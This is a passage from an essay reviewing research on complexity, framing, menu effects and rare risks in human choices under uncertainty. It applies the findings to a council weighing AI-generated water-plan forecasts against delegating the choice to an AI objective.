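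Dissimilar lotteries are harder to compare when each has large advantages, because a person has to weigh those advantages against each other. If the lotteries are alike at most percentiles, the person can ignore those and look at the few where they differ. Lotteries with nearly equal averages are also harder to rank, but D alone accounted for more than three times as much of the predictable variation in error rates as the gap between the averages did.

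In the council's choice between water plans, Plan A, which gives a certain 50, is ahead of Plan B by 70 in the worst 10% of cases and behind it by 20 in the other 90%. D is therefore 14. If the units were dollars, the formula would predict that about 25% of people would misjudge which plan has the higher average. The formula cannot be trusted for Plan C, because the experiments included no loss close to 30,000.

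### A million choices

Enke and Shubatt then applied the formula to almost one million ordinary choices between two lotteries, covering about 11,000 problems. Most of the data came from an experiment that Peterson and colleagues published in 2021. In each of the problems below, the worse option pays about $7 less on average than the better one, but the share of people who chose it varies widely from problem to problem.

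| Worse option | Better option | Predicted error rate | Share choosing the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$21 (25%), $0.50 (37.5%) or $1.50 (37.5%) | $2 for certain | 0% | 4% |
| $18 (99%) or $33 (1%) | $25 for certain | 11% | 9% |
| −$2 (95%) or $28 (5%) | $1 (75%) or $22 (25%) | 13% | 16% |
| $8 (75%) or $52 (25%) | $26 for certain | 24% | 42% |
| −$17 (90%), $34 (5%), $36 (2.5%) or $40 (2.5%) | $19 (50%) or −$29 (50%) | 30% | 43% |

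Dislike of risk cannot explain the fourth row, where the better option is also the safe one.

The same pattern held across the whole dataset. From the simplest problems to the most complex, the share of people choosing the option with the higher average fell by 39 percentage points, toward an even split. Peterson and colleagues had asked each question five times in a row, and the share of people who changed their answer at least once rose by 35 points.

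Enke and Shubatt also compared complexity with prospect theory, the best-known account of how people depart from expected utility. A model in which people simply maximize the average payout, with a fixed amount of random error, explained 46% of the variation in choices. Adding all of prospect theory's adjustments raised this to 58%. Letting the amount of error depend on complexity instead, which takes only one extra parameter, raised it from 46% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues did not make people pay their losses, which is a weakness, but the results were similar for problems without losses and in a smaller experiment where losses counted.

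Some of this inconsistency may be deliberate. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) gave people the same pairs of lotteries repeatedly and found that task difficulty did not explain why they switched choices. People switched more when the lotteries' most noticeable features, such as the chances of their extreme outcomes, conflicted. This fits poorly with the idea that people switch because they cannot do the arithmetic. But a council that switches because of such conflicts still gives different answers to the same forecast.

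### Complicated options and plainly worse ones

Noise pulls choices toward an even split, so people choose the worse plan more often than they otherwise would. Several earlier experiments suggested a different effect, called complexity aversion, in which people like an option less when it has more possible outcomes. Enke and Shubatt list seven papers that found this effect and others that found the opposite.

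Their own data showed no aversion to complex lotteries. In 6,501 problems offering a choice between a lottery and a safe payment, people chose complex lotteries less often than simple ones when the lottery was the better option, but more often when it was the worse one. In the experiment with correct answers, the correlation between a lottery's complexity and how often people picked it was −0.42 when the lottery was the right answer, 0.46 when it was the wrong one, and 0.00 overall. If anything, people chose lotteries with more outcomes slightly more often.

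Random errors can still look like aversion. Experimenters usually offer lotteries that are worth more on average than the safe payment, so errors make people seem to avoid the lottery. When Enke and Shubatt fitted a standard model of risk attitudes to choices where the lottery had the higher average, it implied that people value a 50% chance of $100 at about $41. The same model implied a value of about $51 when fitted to choices where the safe payment was higher. Georgalos and Nabil (2025), in *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion*, also found that in data from another lottery experiment, a set of rules of thumb fit most subjects' choices better than aversion did.

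A council can reduce random errors by voting. If each of nine members independently had a 27% chance of picking the worse plan, the majority would pick it only about 7% of the time. But the members all read the same forecast, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. When most members misread it in the same way, a vote makes the mistake more likely.

People do much better when one option is at least as good as the other at every percentile, which economists call stochastic dominance. In the first row of the table above, only 4% chose the dominated option. The research blog Data Colada reports that in earlier experiments, where people priced each lottery separately, about 3% gave incoherent prices, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it. Once a person has ranked the outcomes, software can use the forecasts to remove dominated plans from the menu without a utility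 function, leaving the person only the harder comparisons.

### The dispute over riskless lotteries

Some departures from the average payout are systematic. People typically pay more than $2.50 for a 10% chance of $25 but less than $22.50 for a 90% chance of it, and the pattern reverses for losses. They also give losses more weight than equal gains. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built prospect theory around these patterns in 1979. Economists now disagree about whether the patterns reflect what people want or errors in valuing lotteries.

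*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this by removing the risk. Subjects saw 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all the boxes, which here is $22.50 for certain, so attitudes to risk can't justify valuing it at any other amount. Yet subjects undervalued and overvalued mirrors in the same pattern as lotteries and to roughly the same degree. The subjects whose valuations strayed furthest from the average for mirrors also strayed furthest for lotteries. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes caused by complexity, and that policy should not treat them as preferences.

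Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalyzed the data in 2025 and found that 75% of subjects made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Simonsohn summarized their work on Data Colada. Among the other 25%, the median subject priced mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Incoherent prices were also far more common than in earlier studies, at 21% of subjects overall and 12.4% of those with no comprehension errors.

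Simonsohn also argued that careless answers can produce a pattern like the one in prospect theory, even when nobody has a distorted view of probability. Suppose 20% of subjects name a random price between $0 and $25 and everyone else names the gamble's average payout. The random prices average $12.50, so the mean price for a 10% chance of $25 rises from $2.50 to $4.50, and the mean price for a 90% chance falls from $22.50 to $20.50.

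Oprea replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the reanalysis depends on using the median. Among the same error-free subjects, mean prices for mirrors still differed from the correct values in the direction of prospect theory, as did about 75% of the individual deviations. Oprea also objected to treating the comprehension questions as a test, because they were meant to teach the rules. Subjects had to correct each answer before continuing, and their error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half as they went along. Oprea said the main argument rests on the correlation between each person's errors with mirrors and with lotteries, which remained strong among error-free subjects.

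The median and the mean are compatible because the typical subject who understood the task priced mirrors correctly, while a minority made errors large enough to move the mean. But the direction of those errors is weak evidence of their cause. On the eight main gambles, a price drawn at random from the possible range would deviate in prospect theory's direction about 80% of the time, because the correct prices lie nearer one end. Careless people would also tend to misprice both mirrors and lotteries, which could produce the correlation. Oprea's data therefore show that confusion can create these patterns, but not how much it contributes to them in ordinary lottery choices.

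*Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) accepted that riskless choices can show the same patterns but objected to what Oprea inferred from this. Kahneman and Tversky never presented the patterns as rational, and wrote that such departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences". They derived the patterns from general features of perception that also apply without risk, so finding them in riskless choices supports prospect theory as a description of behavior. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "preferences". Oprea uses it only for what is good for a person by their own values, while economists often use it for whatever people choose. Wakker added that prospect theory can help correct people's choices, since someone who knows the typical distortions can remove them to estimate what a person wants.

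### Which choices a better chooser would change

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate mistakes from preferences directly. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but perfect reasoning, would choose differently. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, they compared three ways to detect such choices: checking whether people understood the options, asking how confident they were, and looking for the same pattern in riskless tasks.

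A typical task offered a fixed sum or a chance of winning $30, with the fixed sum set $1 above or below the gamble's average. Someone who cared only about averages would take the fixed sum half the time. When subjects first wrote out the payoffs and probabilities of each option, they took the fixed sum 74% of the time. Other tasks multiplied both chances of winning by 0.2. Under the independence axiom, this should change nobody's choice, but subjects chose the riskier option 15 percentage points more often.

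The three methods disagreed about these patterns:

| Method | Main result | What it implies about caution with small sums |
|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | People took the fixed sum 75% of the time when they had described the options correctly and 67% when they had not | Misunderstanding does not cause it |
| Asking about confidence | People took the fixed sum 78% of the time when fairly confident and 43% when not | The lack of caution is the mistake |
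| Matching riskless tasks | People also favored the "safe" option, 64% of the time, when both amounts were certain | Caution is the mistake |

Bernheim and colleagues traced most of the third result to confusion. In the riskless tasks, people only had to pick the larger of two fixed amounts, but one or both amounts appeared as a formula, and some people thought they were gambling. When the design made the absence of risk clearer, or when the analysis covered only people who understood the task, the pattern weakened sharply in the riskless tasks but persisted in the risky ones. This is evidence against Oprea's reading, but it does not prove that caution is a real preference, because the checks for understanding missed about 25% of the objective errors in the riskless tasks.

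Researchers also disagree about what low confidence means. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were unsure about their risky choices, and in half the cases the top reason was that they could not know what they would receive. The researchers took this to mean that people report low confidence without thinking that they chose badly. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (2026) and added a follow-up question. Of those who gave that top reason, 74% said the uncertain payoff made it hard to know which choice was best. But Enke and Graeber agree that confidence can't be used to detect mistakes in every kind of decision, so a council that feels sure of its vote has little evidence that it read the forecasts correctly.

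Suppose the council understands its water forecasts and still prefers Plan A's certain 50 to Plan B's average of 61. If its caution is a mistake, an objective that maximizes average value corrects it and gains the city 11 units on average. If the council instead objects to a 10% chance of ending up at −20, the same objective overrides the council's preference. The evidence supports correcting choices that people reverse when asked again or make because they misread the options, but it gives much less support for correcting caution that remains after people have understood the forecast.

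### Whether better pictures help

A forecast's format can make it easier to read. On a density curve, the chance of an outcome in some range is the area under that part of the curve, which people have to judge by eye. A quantile dotplot replaces the curve with a fixed number of equally likely dots, so people can count the dots in that range. A hypothetical outcome plot animates possible outcomes one at a time, showing more likely ones more often.

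In *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) asked people to estimate probabilities from forecasts of bus arrival times. The estimates varied about 15% more with density curves than with dotplots. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) paid people according to how well they decided when to catch a bus. People who saw dotplots with 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw no information about uncertainty. The dotplots therefore removed more than half of the shortfall from the best possible payoff, although part of that gain came from showing the uncertainty at all.

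A display that improves people's estimates may not improve their choices. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2021) compared intervals, density curves, dotplots and hypothetical outcome plots, each with and without the average marked. The designs that led to the least biased estimates did not lead to the best decisions. Marking the average added a small bias to both estimates and decisions, apparently because it drew attention away from the uncertainty.

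Making people work through a forecast may help as much as redrawing it. In Bernheim and colleagues' riskless tasks, people chose wrongly 24% of the time when they chose straight away, but 11% of the time when they first filled in a table of each option's payoffs. The table did not make people less cautious in the risky tasks, so it seems to have reduced misunderstanding without changing what they wanted.

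### From a handful of outcomes to thousands

The laboratory lotteries had at most nine outcomes, all sums of money. A water forecast could include thousands of combinations of price, illness, drought and damage to the river, and the council would have to decide how good each outcome is before it could weigh them. An AI could do the arithmetic that people fail at in the laboratory. But it needs a number for the value of each outcome to calculate an average, and supplying those numbers means writing an objective.

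Errors also accumulate over repeated comparisons. Hudson's method for searching a million actions takes about twenty comparisons. If a person had an independent 27% chance of error on each one, they would get all twenty right only 0.2% of the time. A nine-member majority vote at each step would raise this to about 25%, if errors were still independent. Some errors would do little harm, because both halves of the search might lead to good plans, but an early error could rule out every good plan.

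In Hudson's proposed debate, two AI systems would shorten the list of outcomes by grouping them. The first debater might group a plan's outcomes into "normal supply", "rationing" and "dam failure". The second could then split a group, such as "rationing" into "no watering of lawns" and "hospitals without water". If the split changes the council's vote, the first grouping hid something important.

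Because the debaters work from a fixed forecast, they can choose which parts of it to reveal but cannot invent outcomes or change probabilities. The council therefore does not have to hear rebuttals of made-up claims. Hudson would also keep the debaters separate from the predictors so that the aim of winning a debate does not affect the forecasts.

Hudson offered this as an untested sketch, and Enke and Shubatt's results suggest that its benefits would be limited. Grouping reduces the number of outcomes, but that number had a fairly small effect on errors in their experiments. People had more difficulty when the options had large advantages in different cases, and an accurate grouping has to keep those advantages visible. For example, two water plans with three groups of outcomes each may still be hard to compare if one is much cheaper in most years and the other is much safer in a drought.

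## How wording and the menu change the choice

People can understand a forecast and still choose differently depending on its wording or the other options offered. These effects are separate from errors caused by complexity, because they appear even when the options are short and the arithmetic is easy.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that a disease would kill 600 people unless the country adopted one of two programs. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

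| Wording | Certain program | Risky program | Chose certain | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people are saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

Both rows describe the same two programs, so no utility function over the number of survivors can explain the majority choice in both rows. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

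They explained it with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each additional life saved or lost matters a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favors the certain program. For the same reason, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favors the gamble.

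### How large the effect is

The effect of wording in the disease problem is real but about half as large as the original experiment suggested. In the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues had 36 groups of participants answer the same questions (*Investigating variation in replicability*, 2014). The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the groups, and it made no difference whether people took part in the United States or elsewhere, online or in a laboratory.

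Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, agree on the direction of the effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) pooled 51 studies. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) collects several other estimates, including one from a 2018 meta-analysis that corrected for journals' preference for positive results.

| Evidence | Effect size (d) |
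|---|---|
| Original experiment, 1981 | 1.13 |
| Meta-analysis of over 100 studies, 1998 | 0.31 |
| Piñon and Gambara | 0.44 |
| Many Labs, about 6,300 people | 0.60 |
| Corrected meta-analysis, 2018 | 0.52 |
| Survey in 49 countries, over 100,000 people | 0.61 (a similar measure, h) |

The original gap between the two wordings was 50 percentage points. A 1999 meta-analysis of problems like the disease problem found a gap of 22 points, with 63% choosing the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. A 2022 experiment that varied the subject, amounts, probabilities and layout found an average gap of 26 points.

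Later evidence also supports the theory behind the effect. In 2019, researchers put 17 of the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the amounts to local incomes. One pair of questions tested framing. In the first, people imagined receiving 1,000 and chose between gaining another 500 for certain and an even chance of gaining another 1,000. In the second, they imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In both, people chose between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000, yet the wording shifted choices in every country. Across all the questions, 12 of the 13 predicted contrasts appeared in the pooled data, although 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

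Expertise offers little protection against framing. Kühberger found no consistent link between people's thinking styles and their susceptibility to framing, and only small effects of skill with numbers. Choosing on behalf of others, as a council does, probably does not help either. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) found almost no difference between professionals' choices for themselves and for other people in framing tasks.

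Voting can enlarge the effect, because the wording pushes every voter the same way. If nine council members voted independently, and each had a 63% chance of choosing the certain option under one wording and a 41% chance under the other, the certain option would win 79% of the time under the first wording and 29% under the second, a difference of 50 points compared with 22 for each member.

Other kinds of framing vary in strength. Describing a single quality in positive or negative terms, such as calling beef 80% lean instead of 20% fat, reliably changes how people judge it. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food in which positive wording improved people's attitudes by d = 0.82, but their intentions by only 0.05. Telling people what they will gain by doing something, instead of what they will lose by not doing it, changes how persuasive a message is by only about d = 0.10,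 and many meta-analyses find no significant effect. The writer of a forecast therefore influences the reader more by how they describe risky outcomes than by urging the reader to act.

### A forecast sets a reference point

In the water example, Plan A is worth 50 for certain, while Plan B is worth 70 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Suppose the city's current supply is worth −20. A forecast could state the plans' outcomes relative to the current supply, to Plan A, or to the best possible result, 70.

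Prospect theory gives a prediction for each. Kühberger reports the value function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

Their weighting counts a 90% chance of a gain as about 0.71 and a 10% chance of a loss as about 0.17. Multiplying these weights by the values gives the scores below.

| Measured from | Plan A | Plan B | Scores (A, B) | Predicted choice |
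|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's supply | A certain gain of 70 | 90% chance of gaining 90, otherwise no change | 42, 37 | A |
| Plan A | No change | 90% chance of gaining 20, 10% chance of losing 70 | 0, −6 | A |
| The best result | A certain loss of 20 | 90% chance of no loss, 10% chance of losing 90 | −31, −20 | B |

The plans are identical in every row, so a council that cares only about the average should always choose B. It would lose 11 units if it let the wording decide its choice in either of the first two rows. The predictions are the same whether losses count 2.25 times as much as gains or 1.955 times, the mean of more than 600 estimates. But the predictions describe a typical person, and in most framing experiments a sizable minority chooses the option the theory doesn't predict.

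Plan C would probably be less sensitive to wording. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* replicates an earlier finding that framing matters less when a probability is extreme, such as 0.01 or 0.99, than when it is moderate. Plan C's disaster has a probability of 0.001, though the council may still misjudge it for other reasons.

A forecast can also make a plan look certain by dividing the future into scenarios. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 42% took the $30. Another group was offered the same chances as a two-stage game, with a 25% chance of reaching the second stage. Before the game began, they had to choose what they would get if they reached it, either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, and 74% took the $30. The second stage made the $30 feel guaranteed, although the chance of getting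 it was still 25%.

A water forecast with a separate page for droughts could have the same effect. If a plan prevents all shortages in a drought but does nothing about burst pipes, the drought page will show complete protection. People value complete protection highly. In an unpublished study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people found a vaccine that halved the risk of a disease more attractive when it worked fully against one of two equally likely strains than when it worked in half of all cases. Hudson's proposal to group outcomes into clusters would need to avoid making partial protection look complete.

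### Accurate sentences that leave something out

Both versions of the disease problem describe the gamble completely but the certain program only partly. One version mentions the 200 people who live but not the 400 who die, and the other does the reverse. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested how much this mismatch affects people's choices by giving different people descriptions that included only the good aspect of an option, only the bad aspect, or both.

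Their model scores a description +1 if it mentions only the good aspect, −1 if it mentions only the bad one, and 0 if it mentions both. The appeal of the gamble then depends on

score of the risky option − score of the certain option

In the original problem, this difference is −1 when the wording is about lives saved and +1 when it is about deaths, so the model predicts the usual reversal. But if the certain program is described as "400 people will not be saved" in the first version and "200 people will not die" in the second, the differences swap and so do people's preferences. DeKay and Dou amplified, eliminated or reversed the framing effect by combining descriptions in different ways.

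All of these descriptions are true, so even if a predictor reported perfectly calibrated probabilities, whoever turned them into sentences could still influence the vote by choosing what to mention. The scoring rules used to encourage honest forecasting do not penalize such omissions, because they apply only to the probabilities.

Some people may respond sensibly to incomplete descriptions. They may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain program better than the gamble, and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which makes it worse. They would then want the same thing in both cases but have different beliefs about the outcomes. DeKay (2026) concludes in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that this ambiguity may be enough to produce framing effects, but that they can occur without it.

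An AI can also adapt its wording to a particular reader. In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people debated online against either another person or GPT-4, a far weaker model than those of late 2026. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. This shows that tailored wording can sway opinions, but GPT-4 was trying to persuade and the participants were not choosing between forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show how often an AI that only summarizes a forecast would sway its reader.

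### What else is on the menu

Adding a plan that nobody wants can change the vote. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that people become more likely to choose one of two options when a third is added that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than the other. Suppose we add Plan D to the water menu, worth 65 with probability 0.9 and −25 with probability 0.1. Plan B is better than D in every case, while Plan A is not, so adding D could lead more people to vote for B.

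In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that such decoys affected choices when people read numerical descriptions of the options, but generally not when they saw pictures of the options or experienced them directly. Forecasts consist largely of numbers, so this limit does little to protect the choice design. But software that removes dominated plans would drop Plan D before the council saw it.

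A long menu may discourage people from choosing in some settings, but there is no general rule that shorter menus are better. In a field experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, 30% of shoppers who stopped at a table with six jams later bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a table with 24. But a 2010 meta-analysis by Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues found an average effect of almost zero across 50 experiments on the number of options, with large differences between experiments.

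A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options appear that leaves all of them available. A 2022 meta-analysis of nudges found an average effect of d = 0.43 across 447 results from 212 publications. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) points out that this average combines different methods, outcomes and populations, so it does not predict the effect of any particular nudge.

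The effect of a default has failed to replicate in at least one case. *Framing the Default* describes an earlier experiment in which people decided whether to receive marketing emails. Both the default and the wording of the question appeared to affect their choices, but a later replication supported only the effect of the wording. A forecast report that marks one water plan as already selected might sway the council, but it is hard to predict by how much.

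The wording of the final question can matter even more. In a 1941 survey, 62% of respondents said the United States should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found a much larger difference between the two questions (d = 1.96), which was significant in 97% of their samples. Similarly, a council might be less willing to "reject" a plan than to decline to "approve" it.

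The order of information also matters, but the size of its effect varies widely. Americans were more willing to admit North Korean reporters to their country if they had first answered whether North Korea should admit American ones. This effect was small (d = 0.30), and only 36% of Klein and colleagues' samples showed it clearly. When people saw a number that was obviously too high or too low before estimating a quantity, such as the height of Mount Everest, their estimates moved toward that number in every sample, with effects between 1.17 and 2.42. A forecast that opens with an extreme figure could therefore distort the estimates that people must make themselves.

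### One at a time or side by side

People sometimes value options differently when they see them together. Wong and Feldman (2025, *Choice Bracketing revisited*) repeated seven experiments on this and related questions with 896 people. In one, participants set salaries for two programmers. One had completed 70 similar projects and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had completed 10 and averaged 4.9. As in the original study, experience counted for more when people saw both candidates than when they saw only one, probably because 70 projects is hard to judge without a comparison.

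A council could have the same difficulty with a figure such as a pollutant's concentration. If it reviewed each plan at a separate meeting, it might give that figure too little weight and rank the plans differently than it would if it saw them side by side.

Separate decisions can also combine badly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
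- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whether they win or lose. When another group saw the combined gambles, all 86 people chose the better one.

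Wong and Feldman's replication supported this finding and five of the other six. The exception tested whether people respond differently to a series of bets when they see the whole series at once, and it showed almost no effect. Making the groups of decisions even broader or narrower than in two of the original experiments had no measurable effect.

A city makes many decisions that affect one another, such as how much water to store and how much flood insurance to buy. An AI with a written objective can evaluate all the combinations together, whereas people who vote on each issue separately may choose a combination they would reject if they saw it whole. When people choose among predicted outcomes, the AI can avoid this problem by forecasting combinations of decisions, but the menu then grows quickly. Ten decisions with three options each have 59,049 combinations.

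### How well the remedies work

The obvious remedy for framing is to show both the gains and the losses in every outcome. Kühberger describes a 2001 experiment by James Druckman in which the framing effect disappeared when the certain program was described as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". Several other experiments with complete descriptions also found no effect.

DeKay and Dou unexpectedly found that some of the effect remained when people chose between complete descriptions, but only 97 of their participants had done so. DeKay therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 people matched to the US population on several characteristics, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and DeKay varied which option came first. Complete descriptions reduced the effect to about half its usual size.

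The wording may explain the difference. DeKay's complete descriptions still used one vocabulary for each group, such as "saved" and "not saved" for one and "die" and "do not die" for the other, while Druckman's used "saved" and "die" together. A forecast that states each outcome in both vocabularies may therefore work better than one that is merely complete, although the evidence comes from different experiments.

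A fixed report format can help in a more limited way. If every plan's description must list the same outcomes in the same order and measure them from the same starting point, the writer cannot describe one plan by its benefits and another by its drawbacks. But someone still has to choose the starting point, and in the water example that choice alone could decide the vote. The council could require two tables, one measuring outcomes from today's supply and the other from the best available result.

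A second report would help most if its writer chose the frame independently. Two copies of one AI following the same template would probably make the same omissions, and their agreement could give the council false confidence. The council might learn more by asking the second AI to argue for a different choice using the same probabilities, since that AI would then have a reason to mention what the first report left out.

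The council could also vote again later, after reading the forecast in a different frame. If the result changed, the members would know that their first vote had depended on the wording, but not which vote was right. Voting again on the same report would be a weaker test, because a frame can produce the same mistake every time. More time may still help. Kühberger cites experiments in which framing effects were smaller when people had to deliberate and larger under time pressure.

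### Objectives have frames too

The delegation design has these problems too, because wording also affects people who write an objective. A council may ask the AI to avoid risk if the questions it answers are about lives saved, but to gamble if they are about deaths. The AI will then apply the resulting utility function to every later decision.

The argument for delegation is that the council faces this danger when it writes or revises the objective, whereas a person who chooses among forecasts faces it with every choice. Even a single search can expose them to it many times, because every comparison in Hudson's halving method comes with a description that could favor one side. The council can also examine one written rule far more thoroughly than hundreds of separate votes. It can have several people answer the same questions framed in different ways, look for contradictions, and publish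 the rule for others to criticize before the AI uses it.

Writing a rule for many cases may also improve judgment. People choose more consistently between gambles that will be played many times, since good and bad luck then tend to balance. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (DeKay, Schley and colleagues, 2016) reports seven studies with 2,391 people, in which repetition reduced but did not eliminate two common violations of expected utility, one of which was the tendency to overvalue certainty.

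The defense is therefore strongest for frequent, similar decisions, such as when to release water from a reservoir, where a council can test one rule carefully instead of voting every week. If the decision is whether to build a reservoir, which a city does once in fifty years, the council would answer one set of questions under either design. It could review its vote as carefully as an objective, so delegation would offer little extra protection from framing.

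## Rare disasters in forecasts and in objectives

Wording aside, Plan C is hard to judge because an outcome that will almost certainly not happen determines whether it is the best or the worst of the three plans. It is worth 80 with probability 0.999 and −30,000 with probability 0.001. Many ordinary summaries of a forecast omit the −30,000 outcome, and people who do see it often give it the wrong weight.

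### How the disaster drops out of a forecast

Forecasters often summarize a distribution with an interval that covers the middle 90% of outcomes. For Plan B, which turns out badly one time in ten, the interval runs from −20 to 70. For Plan C, both ends of the interval are 80. A council that read only the intervals would conclude that C is both better and safer than B, because C's interval leaves out its rare disaster. A 99% interval would leave it out too.

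Simulated futures have the same weakness. If the AI simulates 100 futures under Plan C, the chance that none of them contains the disaster is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%.

| Simulated futures | Chance that none contains the disaster |
|---|---|
| 20 | 98% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

Even when the disaster appears in the sample, the plan's estimated average depends heavily on how many times it appears. In a sample of 1,000 futures, Plan C's average is 80 with no disasters, about 50 with one, and about 20 with two. The AI would need about 28,000 futures to estimate the average to within 11 units, the gap between Plans B and C, 19 times out of 20. A dotplot with 50 dots is also too coarse to show how rare the disaster is, since each dot represents 2% of outcomes.

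The AI can avoid these problems by running more simulations or by stating the probability. But a simulation can only give the risk implied by its model, and the council needs to know whether that risk is right. If p is the probability of the disaster, Plan C's average is 80 − 30,080p, which exceeds Plan B's 61 when p is below about 0.00063. At 0.0005, for example, Plan C's average is about 65, the highest of the three plans.

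Suppose the council could look at 30,000 other cities that had adopted the same plan. It should expect about 15 disasters if the risk is 0.0005 and 30 if it is 0.001. If it chose the higher figure whenever it counted 22 or more disasters, and the lower figure otherwise, it would be wrong about 5% of the time whichever figure was true. With fewer cities it would be wrong more often, and no council has 30,000 comparable reservoirs to count. Even 1,000 cities without a disaster would be weak evidence for the lower risk, because that result is only 1.65 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

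### Reading about a risk and sampling it

People tend to give a small probability too much weight when they read it and too little when they learn about the risk by watching outcomes. In the version of prospect theory that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, for example, a stated 0.001 chance of a loss counts as about 0.008, although the formula comes from experiments with larger probabilities.

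In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between small gambles. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The others saw two unlabeled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample payoffs before choosing one for a real payoff.

| Certain option | Gamble | Took the gamble after reading | Took the gamble after sampling |
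|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |
| Gain 3 | 10% chance of gaining 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Gain 3 | 80% chance of gaining 4 | 36% | 88% |

The gamble in the top row is the one most like Plan C, and twice as many people took it after sampling. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times in total. If students tried a gamble seven times, about half of them would never see an outcome with a 10% chance. Across six problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the top-row problem, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also mattered more, since the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices and the first half predicted 59%.

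Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found that choices differed between the two ways of learning by 9.7 percentage points on average, compared with 36 in the original experiment. When one option was certain, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the rare outcome became rarer. It almost vanished when both options were risky. In 36% of trials, people decided without having seen every possible outcome.

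Researchers disagree about what happens to the description-experience gap once people have seen a representative sample. Wulff and colleagues found that some of the gap persisted. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that it reversed after they controlled for sampling errors. This dispute matters little for a risk of one in a thousand, because almost nobody would draw enough samples to see the rare outcome. *The Experience-Experience Gap* (2025) also points to missing information as the cause of the gap. It reports an exploratory analysis in which the attitudes of people who learned from experience to lopsided distributions matched those of people who read descriptions only when the task let them learn the full distribution.

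The gap could also lead a council and its experts to weigh the same risk differently. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents read that figure, while doctors also remember many patients who had no such reaction. Similarly, an engineer who has run reservoirs for thirty years without a failure may give Plan C's disaster less weight than a council member who read about it last week.

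### The plan that usually wins

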